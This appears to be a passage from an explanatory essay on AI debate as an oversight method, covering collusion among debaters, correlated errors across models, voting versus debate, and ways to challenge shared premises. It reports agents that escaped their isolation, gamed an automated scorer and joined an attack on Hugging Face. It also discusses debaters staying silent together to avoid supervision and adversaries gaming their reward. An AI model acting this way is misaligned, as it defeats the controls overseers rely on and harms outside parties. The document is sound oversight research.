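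Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, provide some evidence on whether trained agents form such coalitions. They studied cases in which two players would gain by cooperating against the rest but have a reason not to trust each other. The reason may be greed, because a player gains by betraying an ally, or fear, because a betrayed player ends up worse off than if they had never cooperated. The table above shows a case of fear. They generated 1,000 simple games with three players and two actions each, and 54% contained a dilemma of this kind.

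They then trained agents on two of these games. In one, called Matching, a player who chooses differently from the other two loses. One player made the same choice every time. The other two could have earned 1/2 each by both choosing the opposite, but they learned to copy it and earned 1/3 each. In the other game, where a player wins outright by being the odd one out, the pair could have averaged 3/8 each but ended up with nothing. Alliances formed once Hughes and colleagues let agents offer each other contracts in a toy model of economic competition.

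Hughes and colleagues regard the lack of alliances as a failure of training, but someone designing a debate would welcome it. It suggests that debaters trained separately, each on its own reward and with no way to make binding promises, won't easily form a coalition. I wouldn't rely on this result too much, though, because of the games it comes from.

In Matching, a player loses nothing by deserting its ally, so little keeps the alliance together. But in the table above, Bob loses 0.05 by deserting, so training could stay at the coalition once it got there. Language models have also been trained on a great deal of text about alliances, and they can propose one in an ordinary debate statement.

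### Do large groups collude?

Three debaters are still few. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that designers can readily prevent collusion among question-answering AI systems, even superintelligent ones, partly by using more of them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts the argument, lists six conditions that help collusion and six that hinder it. The last column of the table applies these conditions to a debate between two copies of one model.

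| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Debate between two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Two |
| Survives a defector | Fails if anyone defects | Either debater can end it by speaking |
| Similar actors | Different histories, opposed objectives | Same weights, opposed rewards |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Each reads all that the other says |
| Repeated, observable decisions | Single decisions, hard to observe | Several turns in full view |
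| Common knowledge of all this | No such knowledge | Copies can guess each other's situation |

In most rows, ordinary debate has the condition that makes collusion easier. Adding Carol improves only the first row, and only slightly. Drexler's designs change several rows at once. Some systems propose answers and others criticize them, the systems communicate little, and fixed models treat each problem as a single decision with no history. Carol could, for instance, read only the question and the opening answers and submit one criticism. This would make collusion harder, but she could no longer reply when Alice and Bob call the log unreliable.

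The argument for adding debaters assumes that they decide independently whether to point out a flaw. Suppose each debater who knows of a flaw stays silent 90% of the time, and one debater speaking up is enough to expose it. If they decide independently, three debaters all stay silent in $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of debates, and twenty in $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$. If all twenty reason alike and always reach the same decision, the figure stays at 90%.

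Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, expects capable systems to work out how to cooperate with each other. He thinks it is hubris to expect twenty entities much smarter than their designers to betray each other when they could all do better by cooperating. They could model one another and cooperate whenever they expected enough cooperation in return. In his view, they would exclude humans, who can't model them well enough to take part. He allows that two systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but doubts that current training can instil goals so precisely. He also accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but questions how useful they would be.

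Drexler replies that dismissing a promising approach requires something closer to a theorem than a general appeal to intelligence. He also rejects the idea that the systems would be twenty minds with their own plans. He argues that a system can perform a task at a superintelligent level without having goals beyond that task, and he thinks limited systems could do very useful work in engineering and testing defences.

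Yudkowsky's argument assumes that all twenty debaters can gain by staying silent. In a zero-sum debate they can't all gain reward, because what nineteen win the twentieth loses, so the twentieth has every reason to speak. But training may have left them all with a common aim outside the debate, such as avoiding closer supervision, and then they can all gain by silence whatever the scoring rule. The dispute therefore depends on whether opposed rewards produce opposed aims, and on whether the debaters' decisions are independent. Neither side has settled these questions for systems much more capable than people. For present debaters, Drexler's list is a useful check on a design, but it doesn't support adding debaters while changing nothing else.

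### A large group that did coordinate

An incident in July 2026 showed how quickly many agents can organize themselves. OpenAI was running agents that were meant to be isolated from one another on a benchmark of hacking tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

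Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they shared the goal of tricking the automated scorer into passing them. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group, occasionally under pressure from other agents. One called off such an experiment because the risk to its own task was too high. The agents assigned work and set rules for vetoes, which they didn't always follow. More than 90% of the 533 agents already on the message board quickly joined the attack. They recognized that it was outside their task but thought it would help the group's research, and METR also describes them as generally inclined to help their peers.

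This is a problem for anyone who relies on adding debaters or isolating them. In this case, a larger group meant more discoveries to share and more recruits, and the designers' limits on communication failed. Similarity among the participants may also have contributed. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the main model involved was an internal one and that a second model accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

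But the agents were apparently not in a zero-sum game. Nothing in METR's account suggests that one agent's pass made another fail, so they could all benefit from the same trick. No agent would have gained by reporting the others, and an agent that refused to join could not stop them. A debate can change both conditions, since Carol is rewarded for exposing Alice and Bob and speaks directly to the judge. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how debaters with opposed rewards would behave. It is stronger evidence that agents will make sacrifices for a group, which the payoffs in the coalition table leave out. A designer who relies on those payoffs should check that the debaters cannot communicate outside the transcript.

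### More debaters or more votes

In multi-agent debate, where the debaters don't compete, adding more of them usually raises accuracy. *Voting or Consensus?* varied the two dimensions separately on yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning.

*Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that, with three rounds of discussion, accuracy rose as the group grew from one agent towards ten. Accuracy fell when the group stayed at three agents and discussed for more rounds before voting.

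A larger group also produces more answers, and a majority vote among separate answers improves accuracy without any debate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) formally describes debate as $N$ agents generating $N\times T$ answers over $T$ rounds, so a fair comparison takes the majority vote over $N\times T$ separate answers.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) made this comparison with small models, testing three agents debating for three rounds against a vote among nine separate answers. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics problems, 6.6 on a broad multiple-choice exam and 5.7 on commonsense questions. It had no advantage over voting on the first two, and it lost to voting by 2.3 points on commonsense questions. The debating agents also processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total, mostly because they reread each other's transcripts every round.

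Debate led uniform teams to overturn 42.9% of the majorities that were wrong after the first round, and mixed teams to overturn 63.7%. But voting over nine answers was at least as accurate on the same budget.

Other comparisons found similar results. *Debate or Vote* (2025) tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks and found that a majority vote did about as well as debate in most cases. Accuracy rose as the group grew from one agent to five, which the paper attributes mainly to having several answers to combine. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) set the same compute limit for both methods. Debate was only slightly better on average because its wins and losses on individual questions largely cancelled out.

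For average accuracy, then, a designer should try voting first. Voting is no remedy for a shared error, however. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $p$ each time. The majority of nine independent answers is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{9-k}.$$

If nine models answer independently and each is right with probability $p = 0.6$, the majority is right 73% of the time. If $p = 0.4$, the majority is right only 27% of the time, so voting makes a common mistake more likely to be the final answer. Nine models that all learned the 50-litre figure from the manual will vote for an answer based on it.

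These experiments don't show whether Carol is worth adding to an oversight debate, because none of them rewarded an agent for defeating the others. A designer could test this by giving Alice and Bob a false premise that Carol doesn't get, then comparing the result with a two-person debate of the same total length in which only Alice gets the premise. The designer should count how often someone exposes the premise and how often the judge believes Carol when the other two contradict her. If the judge usually sides with the majority, adding a third debater has given the shared error a second defender.

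## Choosing debaters whose errors differ

Carol can attack the 50-litre figure only if she doesn't believe it herself. Suppose that, with probability $c$, all the debaters miss a flaw for a common reason, such as having learned from the same outdated manual. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability $p$. The chance that all $n$ debaters miss the flaw is then

$$c+(1-c)\,p^n.$$

With $c=0.15$ and $p=0.3$, the chance that every debater misses the flaw is 22.7% with two debaters, 17.3% with three, and 15.2% with five. It never falls below 15%, because extra debaters shrink only the second term. If the designer instead replaces Bob with someone who learned from other sources, and this lowers $c$ to 0.05, the chance that two debaters both miss the flaw is 13.6%, which is lower than any number of debaters could reach with the original $c$.

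### What discussion adds to the first answers

Discussion often fails to bring out what the debaters missed separately. *Debate or Vote* explains why with a simple mathematical model of multi-agent debate. Each agent keeps a weight for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and it gives the answer with that probability. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent, itself included, that gave that answer.

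Take five identical agents that each put a weight of 2 on the right answer and 3 on wrong ones, so their belief in the right answer is 0.4. On average, two of the five will answer correctly. Each agent's belief then becomes $(2+2)/(5+5)$, which is still 0.4. If four happen to answer correctly, belief rises to 0.6, and if none do, it falls to 0.2, but these movements cancel out on average. Let $p_{i,t}$ be agent $i$'s belief in the right answer after round $t$, and $\alpha_{t-1}$ all the agents' weights before that round. Then

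$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{i,t}\mid\alpha_{t-1}]=p_{i,t-1}.$$

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A single debate can drift a long way in either direction, but discussion does not change the expected belief, so the agents' first beliefs determine how often each agent is right on average.

The result requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This is true if the agents are identical and all read each other, but it can fail if each agent reads only some of the others, or if the agents differ. An agent that starts with a belief of 0.2 among peers at 0.6 will tend to move up, while its peers move down. But if everyone reads everyone and all carry the same total weight, the group's overall belief is still a martingale, so mixing different agents doesn't by itself improve the average.

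The model also assumes that agents count answers without checking them. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each agent's own critique of what it has read. An agent's expected belief in the right answer then rises if its critique favours that answer more strongly than the agent already did, and falls if the critique favours it less. For example, Bob's belief should move towards the truth if he checks Alice's 50 litres against the fuel log, but he will become more confident in the wrong figure if he checks it against the outdated manual.

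The experiments in *Debate or Vote* fit the simple model only roughly. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B barely changed on commonsense questions (82.3% to 83.4%) but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B improved from 63.4% to 69.8% on arithmetic in a single round. Debate can therefore help or harm. The martingale is better understood as describing debaters with no particular ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

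### Varying the answers of one model

If the first answers matter this much, a designer can try to improve the mix before the debate begins. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, from January 2026, does this without adding a second model:

1. Ask one model the question ten times.
2. Choose five of the ten responses so that they contain as many different final answers as possible.
3. Start a multi-agent debate from these five responses, with each debater also stating its confidence from 0 to 10, and end it with a majority vote.

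Suppose the model uses the 80-litre figure one time in ten. Five ordinary samples include it 41% of the time, and ten samples 65%. The selection step then keeps it unless there are more than five different answers. If the model never produces that figure, selection can't help. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, doesn't help much either. When the researchers tried it, they got more varied wording, and sometimes other languages, but not a larger number of different answers.

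The paper proves that varied selection can't lower the chance of a correct result, provided that a debate is at least as likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers. The proof depends almost entirely on this condition, which can fail. If seven of the ten responses are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, five responses chosen at random include 3.5 right ones on average, while the varied selection includes two right ones and all three wrong ones.

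A second theorem concerns confidence. If debaters weight each answer by its stated confidence, and confident answers are right more often, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{i,t}\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]\ \ge\ p_{i,t-1},$$

where $\mathcal F_{t-1}$ is the history of the debate so far. Belief in the right answer now tends to rise. In the example with five agents, suppose that two answer correctly with confidence 0.8 and three answer wrongly with confidence 0.5. Belief in the right answer rises from 0.4 to $(2+1.6)/(5+3.1)\approx0.44$. If the wrong answers have the higher confidence, it falls to about 0.36. A shared error is often of this second kind, since debaters who all learned 50 litres from a manual have no reason to doubt it. Confidence can be a good guide across thousands of questions and still make things worse on exactly these.

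The researchers trained the models to state confidence that matched their accuracy and to consider the others' confidence. With both changes, debate beat a majority vote on all eight test sets for both models, by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the vote used only five answers, so some of the gain may come from the debate's extra computation. On the broadest exam, varied selection without the confidence training scored 2.1 and 2.4 points below the vote for the two models.

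With varied selection, the share of debates that started with at least one right answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. The increase for Qwen is surprisingly large, because the average number of distinct answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61. For that to happen, about three in four of the added answers would have to be right, even though the model gave them less often.

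### How much the errors of different models overlap

Debaters built on different models still make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one set, where chance would give 33%, and 42% on the other, where chance would give 13%. Sharing a developer added 2 to 7 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on the set where the researchers could measure it. Choosing debaters from different developers therefore removes only a small part of the overlap.

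Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are usually right will usually agree, even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Let $a_{\text{obs}}$ be how often two models agree, and $a_{\text{exp}}$ how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Their measure is

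$$\kappa=\frac{a_{\text{obs}}-a_{\text{exp}}}{1-a_{\text{exp}}}.$$

In the earlier example with 200 ten-option questions, Alice and Bob were each right 70% of the time. They were both right on 120 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 30, so they agreed 75% of the time. Independent debaters would agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on a wrong one 1% of the time. That gives $\kappa=(0.75-0.50)/0.50=0.5$, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.)

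Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and using a different architecture, Mamba, didn't seem to be enough to avoid it. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which a designer would normally use.

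More recent measurements support the same conclusion. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where AI judges chose the better of two responses, errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and at 0.40 between judges from the Gemini family. Judges shared fewer errors across the frontier and open-weight groups than within either group. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

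The closest case to the fuel debate is *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which models made rough numerical estimates. Errors of different models correlated at 0.59, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. Liu and colleagues give a formula for how many independent answers $N$ correlated ones are worth:

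$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. Thirty estimates with a correlation of 0.59 are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited supply would be worth only 1.7.

### Why pairwise correlations can mislead

The designer can't work out how often a whole group will fail from the correlation between pairs alone. In the example with 200 questions, Alice and Bob each missed 60, including 40 that both missed. A common cause with $c\approx0.18$ and $p\approx0.14$ would produce these counts. So would 90 hard questions that each debater independently misses two times in three. The two explanations lead to very different predictions for larger groups.

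| Number of debaters | Questions all miss, common cause | Questions all miss, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 37 | 27 |
| 10 | 37 | 2 |

Adding debaters works well if their errors overlap because some questions are hard, but it barely helps if the errors have a common cause. To find out which explanation applies, the designer can have several candidates answer the same questions separately and count the questions that all of them miss.

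*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) counted the questions that 15 frontier models all got wrong. There were 16 out of 480 in one mix of tests and 6 out of 200 in a harder set, or about 3% of each. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs of models predicted only 0.1% and 0.5%. The gap remained when the researchers used one model per provider. The 3% figure is rough because the counts are small and a wrong answer key could also make all 15 models appear wrong. It also comes from exam questions that these models mostly answer correctly, and the share may be much higher on the questions for which people want to use debate as oversight.

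*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed, the most popular wrong answer would have been chosen by about 23% of them. Its actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, so on some questions all 37 models gave the same wrong answer.

The hiring experiment in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows a similar floor. Each simulated firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Random rankings would have left out only $0.75^{20}\approx0.3\%$. But some of those applicants may have been a poor fit, so the 20% may not all be shared mistakes.

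### Other ways to make debaters differ

Since a different developer gives limited protection, the designer can also vary the following:

- **Training data.** Different training data would address a shared blind spot at its source. In practice, most designers can't choose what a model learned, and developers draw on much of the same public text.
- **Information.** Giving Bob the fuel log is much easier than retraining him, and it works even if he and Alice are copies. The designer has to know which documents might contradict a shared belief, though. A general search of station records would be less targeted but might turn up a problem nobody had suspected.
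- **Tools.** A debater that reads the tank's flow meter gets a figure that doesn't depend on what it learned in training. If both debaters use the same faulty meter, however, they have a new shared error.
- **Reasoning method.** If Alice uses the manual and Bob works from delivery records, a large difference between their answers would reveal the problem.
- **Persona.** The designer can tell one copy to answer as an engineer and another as an accountant. This may change what each pays attention to, but both copies still believe the manual.

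*Debate or Vote* tested personas by assigning roles such as mathematician, lawyer and programmer to copies of Qwen. On school mathematics, the best debate scored 89.0%, compared with 93.7% for a majority vote. On medical questions, debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of only five questions out of 272.

The evidence for assigning ways of thinking is somewhat better. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) assigned each copy of a model a way of thinking, such as analytical or analogical reasoning, and repeated the assignment in every round. They also showed each copy only the two responses least like its own. They ran each creative task 15 times and scored the variety of the results from 1 (all the same) to 15. On scientific ideas, Qwen3-8B scored 2.54 without debate and 2.47 with ordinary debate. Personas raised the score to 2.58,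 and the new method raised it to 3.04. The new method's ideas scored slightly lower for quality than those from ordinary debate (71.5 compared with 74.0 out of 100), though on other tasks quality was about the same or better.

Debaters with varied ideas can still make the same error, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't test questions with a right answer. Their method could produce five original arguments that all rely on the 50-litre figure. Assigning debaters different methods is more promising when the designer can check that the methods use different premises.

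### When one debater is stronger

A debater that makes different mistakes is often weaker overall, which can cancel out the benefit. Suppose Alice gets 60 of 200 questions wrong, and the designer has two candidates for her opponent. One is more accurate but similar to her, while the other is less accurate but makes different mistakes.

| | Similar candidate | Different candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 130 | 95 |
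| Only Alice right | 10 | 45 |
| Only the candidate right | 20 | 35 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 25 |

The different candidate leaves fewer questions on which neither debater has the right answer. But it also disagrees with Alice on 45 questions where she is right, and could mislead the judge on each of them. If the judge settles a fraction $s$ of disagreements correctly, the debates give $130+30s$ right answers with the similar candidate and $95+80s$ with the different one. The different candidate is better only if $s$ is above 0.7. If $s$ is below about 0.56, taking Alice's answers without any debate is better than having her debate the different candidate.

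This calculation treats all disagreements alike, but the judge may favour the stronger debater even when it is wrong. If the judge sides with Alice nine times in ten, debates with the different candidate give about 139 right answers, compared with 140 for Alice alone. The candidate has the right answer on 35 questions that Alice gets wrong, but it loses nearly all of those debates. Irving and colleagues recommended debaters with the same weights to prevent this kind of mismatch.

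In multi-agent debate, the weaker model may also be unable to recognize a good argument. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) suggests this based on tests with logic puzzles. When the group's consensus was wrong, two stronger models moved to the right answer 34.4% and 30.0% of the time, compared with only 3.6% for a weaker model. Having a strong partner didn't reliably help. In one set of puzzles, the teammates of a stronger model corrected themselves 80% of the time, while the teammates of a weaker one did so 93% of the time. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) therefore separates what a peer can supply from how the receiving model responds to it.

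A majority vote can also fail to benefit from differences among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote among fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For nearly every question, at least one model was right, but voting could not show which one. The paper recommends using better models or grounding answers in legal sources instead of relying on consensus. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that more independent groups of judges did not always produce the most accurate majority vote.

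*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proposes choosing models by both their accuracy and how their errors overlap. It represents the overlap with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model in which a common factor can make several AI models fail together. A statistical model of this kind greatly underestimated how often all 15 frontier models were wrong, so the designer should still count such failures directly.

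The designer can test whether the judge follows the argument or the stronger debater by running each debate twice on questions with known answers. Alice defends the right answer the first time, and her opponent defends it the second time. If the judge is right much more often when Alice defends the right answer, the debaters are too unequal for this judge. The designer can avoid this problem by using two copies of the same model and giving only one of them the fuel log. The copies argue equally well but know different things, although they still share every belief that the log doesn't contradict.

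## Finding and attacking assumptions that all debaters accept

Even debaters chosen to differ share many beliefs, and these rarely come up in an ordinary debate. A designer can make the shared beliefs a separate subject of debate.

### Listing premises and challenging the most important

The procedure below combines a method of attacking a plan's assumptions, taken from research on human groups, with ways to look for errors that nobody disputes, taken from work on language models. No single work proposes this combination.

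1. Each debater answers alone and lists the premises that its answer needs, with a source for each.
2. A person or a separate model compares the lists and marks the premises that all the debaters accept.
3. For each common premise, the same person or model picks a bad but possible case and works out how far the answer would move. The premise with the largest change goes first.
4. A challenger argues that this premise is false or unsupported, and the debaters reply.
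5. The judge rules on the premise, preferably after someone has checked a record or taken a measurement. If the premise fails, the debaters answer again without it.

Suppose that Alice and Bob both list four premises in the fuel debate. The table starts from Bob's answer of 36 days, and the bad cases are invented.

| Premise on both lists | Bad case | Answer in the bad case | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
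| The station burns 50 litres a day | Cold weather doubles consumption | 18 days | 18 days |
| The tank holds 2,000 litres | The gauge reads 100 litres too high | 34.2 days | 1.8 days |
| All the fuel is usable | 50 litres are sludge | 35.1 days | 0.9 days |
| The tank doesn't leak | It loses 1 litre a day | 35.3 days | 0.7 days |

The consumption figure ranks first by a wide margin. The challenger asks where it comes from, and the debaters cite the manual. The challenger then points out, without needing to know the right figure, that the manual is old and that the station keeps a fuel log. Someone reads the log and finds that the station uses 80 litres a day, and the debaters recalculate and get 22.5 days.

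The ranking leaves out how likely the debaters think each premise is to be false. Suppose Alice and Bob put a 1% chance on the consumption figure being wrong and a 20% chance on the gauge being wrong. Multiplying the change by these chances would score the consumption figure 0.18 and the gauge 0.36, so the challenger would attack the gauge. A shared error is something the debaters believe, so weighting by their confidence pushes it down the list. For the same reason, the debaters shouldn't choose the bad cases. A fixed rule, such as using the worst value on record at any comparable station, would be safer.

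### Why similar models settle on the same misconception

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) formalizes this problem. It assumes that a model first infers a latent concept from a question, meaning the idea or fact behind the words, and then writes a response that expresses it. For example, if the question is whether Abraham Lincoln wrote the letter in the film *Saving Private Ryan*, the concept is the scene in which a character reads the letter aloud.

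In a multi-agent debate, an agent infers the concept from the other agents' responses as well as from the question. Let $x$ be the question, $z_1,\dots,z_n$ the responses from the last round, $\theta$ a concept, and $\phi_i$ everything that is particular to agent $i$, such as its training. The probability that the agent next writes $z_i'$ is then proportional to

$$\sum_{\theta} P(z_i'\mid\theta,\phi_i)\,P(x\mid\theta,\phi_i)\,P(\theta\mid\phi_i)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta,\phi_i).$$

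The first three factors describe what the agent would write on its own. The product at the end is the skew from the responses it has read, and each response that fits a concept multiplies that concept's weight.

Suppose an agent on its own favours 80 litres over 50 by three to one, and a response based on 50 litres is twice as likely under the 50-litre concept as under the 80-litre one. Two such responses cut the odds to 3 to 4, which lowers the agent's belief in 80 litres from 75% to 43%. Four cut the odds to 3 to 16, which lowers it to 16%. But if all four responses rely on the same manual, the agent has counted one piece of evidence four times.

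Estornell and Liu use this formula to prove that when all the agents are copies of one model, the chance that a round changes the most likely concept approaches zero as the number of copies grows. They also prove that when many responses point to the same concept, that concept comes to determine the next response regardless of the dissenting responses or the question itself. These results depend on the strong simplification that once an agent has inferred a concept, nothing else in the question or the responses affects what it writes.

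They also define a misconception. Let $\theta^*$ be the true concept and $D(\theta^*)$ the questions that arise from it. A model has a misconception if there is a false concept $\theta'$ for which

$$P_{x\sim D(\theta^*)}\big[\,P(x\mid\theta',\phi_i)>P(x\mid\theta^*,\phi_i)\,\big]>\tfrac12.$$

The model treats the false concept as a better explanation than the true one for more than half of these questions. Average accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share the same misconception. In one case, several models answered a question about the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads". They all connected it with West Virginia but confused West Virginia with Virginia, so they all answered incorrectly. Estornell and Liu doubt that adding models would help, because models learn from highly correlated data.

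### Pruning responses and refuting errors

Estornell and Liu propose three changes to what the agents read between rounds, and apply them in this order:

1. Quality pruning keeps the responses that are closest in meaning to the question. In practice, a program compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
2. Diversity pruning keeps the responses that differ most from one another.
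3. Misconception refutation asks a model to list the errors in each remaining response, and then to correct the response with as few changes as possible.

Only the last of these can address a premise that everyone accepts. Suppose six copies all assume a figure of 50 litres a day, and four of them answer 40 days while two answer 36. Diversity pruning would keep both answers in the debate, but both rely on the wrong figure. The theorem supporting diversity pruning concerns misconceptions that at least half the agents have. Its proof works because pruning tends to keep responses from agents without the misconception, and there are no such responses if every agent has it.

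According to the theorem, refutation makes the right answer more likely, but the proof assumes that a corrected response is closer to the truth than the original. A model that accepts the manual might wrongly change 80 litres to 50, so the theorem offers no assurance in the case that matters most here.

The experiments used groups of six models over ten rounds, on yes-or-no questions about a passage, high-school exam questions, questions that invite common misconceptions (the TruthfulQA test), and arithmetic. The table gives the percent accuracy of six copies of GPT-3.5.

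| Test | One model | Ordinary debate | Quality pruning only | Diversity pruning only | Refutation only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 80 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 83 | 85 |
| High-school exams | 73 | 74 | 73 | 72 | 75 | 79 |
| TruthfulQA | 61 | 63 | 62 | 58 | 65 | 69 |
| Arithmetic | 53 | 88 | 86 | 85 | 92 | 93 |

Estornell and Liu tested four models this way, for sixteen pairings of a model and a test. All three changes together beat ordinary debate in 13 pairings and lost in one. Refutation alone won 11 and lost 3. Diversity pruning alone won one and lost 13, and quality pruning alone did almost as badly. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the contrast between refuting and pruning is consistent.

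Refutation raised accuracy on arithmetic by up to 16 percentage points over ordinary debate, but never by more than 2 points on TruthfulQA, which comes closest to testing for shared false beliefs. We'd expect this if a model can spot a calculation error more easily than a falsehood it believes. The full method added up to 6 points on TruthfulQA, but it also called the models more often than ordinary debate, and Estornell and Liu did not compare it with a vote among separate answers that used as many calls. All four models are also weak by 2026 standards.

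### Remembering where past debates went wrong

*Remember and Reweight* uses the same formula and argues that most remedies address only the skew. If the agents' own beliefs are already wrong, weakening their influence on each other doesn't correct those beliefs. Its method, R²-MAD, therefore gives each agent a memory of earlier debates whose correct answers are known.

Before each round of revision, an agent looks up past debates that resemble the current one. How it chooses among them depends on the share of agents who agree on the most popular answer. Call this share $C$. The weight on relevant and successful cases is

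$$\lambda=1-0.9\,C,$$

and the remaining weight goes to variety. When three agents give three different answers, $\lambda$ is 0.7, so the agent mostly sees similar debates in which it ended up right. When two of the three agree, $\lambda$ falls to 0.4, and more varied cases come in. The aim is to remind agents of earlier majorities that turned out to be wrong. The rule doesn't actually look for such cases, though. It only stops giving so much preference to the successes.

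The memory also gives each agent a track record. If an agent's similar responses in the retrieved cases were mostly right, the other agents see its new response labelled "high confidence". If they were mostly wrong, the label is "low confidence". In the formula, giving each response a weight of one half would make four mistaken agents count as two. Belief in 80 litres in the earlier example would then fall to 43% instead of 16%, so the weights reduce the shift towards the majority's error but don't reverse it.

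With three agents and three rounds, R²-MAD was on average 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points more accurate than ordinary debate for each of the five models tested. The gains were larger on questions where most agents started out wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on those questions rose from 17.4% to 27.1% in engineering and from 17.6% to 29.4% in economics. With the stronger Qwen3-8B, however, every debate method got fewer than 10% of such economics questions right.

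Part of the benefit came from protecting agents who were already right. When most agents began with a wrong answer to an engineering question, Qwen2.5-7B agents that had the right one abandoned it in 41% of cases without the confidence labels and in 25.5% with them. The labels reduced such losses in nine of the twelve combinations of three models and four tests. This protection counters conformity, so it only helps when an agent disagrees with the majority. The evaluation also ended a debate as soon as all three agents agreed, so if they agreed on a wrong answer at the start, they would apparently never have consulted the memory.

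The memory is useful because it brings in knowledge from outside the debate, namely which past answers were right. Access to that knowledge was not enough to match R²-MAD. Across four comparisons, a single model averaged 59.9% without the memory and 62.0% when it read cases from it, while R²-MAD averaged 66.3%. Choosing the past cases at random lowered R²-MAD's average to 63.5%. The paper warns that a memory built from mistaken debates could strengthen a false consensus, and recommends auditing the memory before any important use. The method took about one and a half to two times as long as ordinary debate.

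Past debates about other stations might show that manuals often understate fuel consumption. That would give Alice and Bob a reason to doubt the 50 litres even though neither knows the right figure. A designer could use the same record when ranking premises. If other stations used up to 60% more fuel than their manuals stated, the bad case for consumption should be at least 80 litres a day.

### An adversary with no side to defend

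Bob has little to gain from attacking the consumption figure because he also has an answer that depends on it. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) removes that conflict with an adversary who has no answer to defend. The proposal trains two models, a predictor and an adversary, with a human judge. For a yes-or-no question it works like this:

1. The predictor states the probability that the judge will say yes at the end of the procedure.
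2. The adversary writes an argument intended to move that prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The predictor makes a new prediction, and the two models repeat the exchange until the predictions stop changing.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final view.
5. Training rewards the predictor for having been close to the judge's final view at every step. It rewards the adversary for how far each argument moved the prediction.

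After training, the developer discards the adversary and uses the predictor to answer questions. The name comes from a comparison with prediction markets. The predictor posts a price, and the adversary is like a trader who can change the outcome and profits from moving the price. A stable price means the adversary has found no further argument that would change the judge's mind.

Suppose the question is whether the fuel will last 30 days, and the predictor gives a probability of 90%. If the adversary brings up the reserve, the prediction might drop only to 88%, because 36 days is still more than 30, and the adversary earns 0.02. If the adversary shows the fuel log, the prediction drops to 5%, and the adversary earns 0.85. The adversary now earns the most by attacking the premise that supports every argument in the debate. Hubinger expects the result to resemble that of debate, except that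 the judge will have considered all potentially convincing positions, not just the best two.

The scheme needs an adversary that seeks only the reward for its current step. An adversary that planned ahead could collect more reward by revealing the log a little at a time, or be rewarded for misleading the judge and again for correcting the error. Hubinger considers this kind of short-sightedness easier to verify than the kind debate needs, because an overseer only has to detect whether a model is planning over several steps, not how far ahead it plans. He also proposes letting each new adversary question a saved copy of the previous one, so it can earn reward by exposing the earlier adversary's lies.

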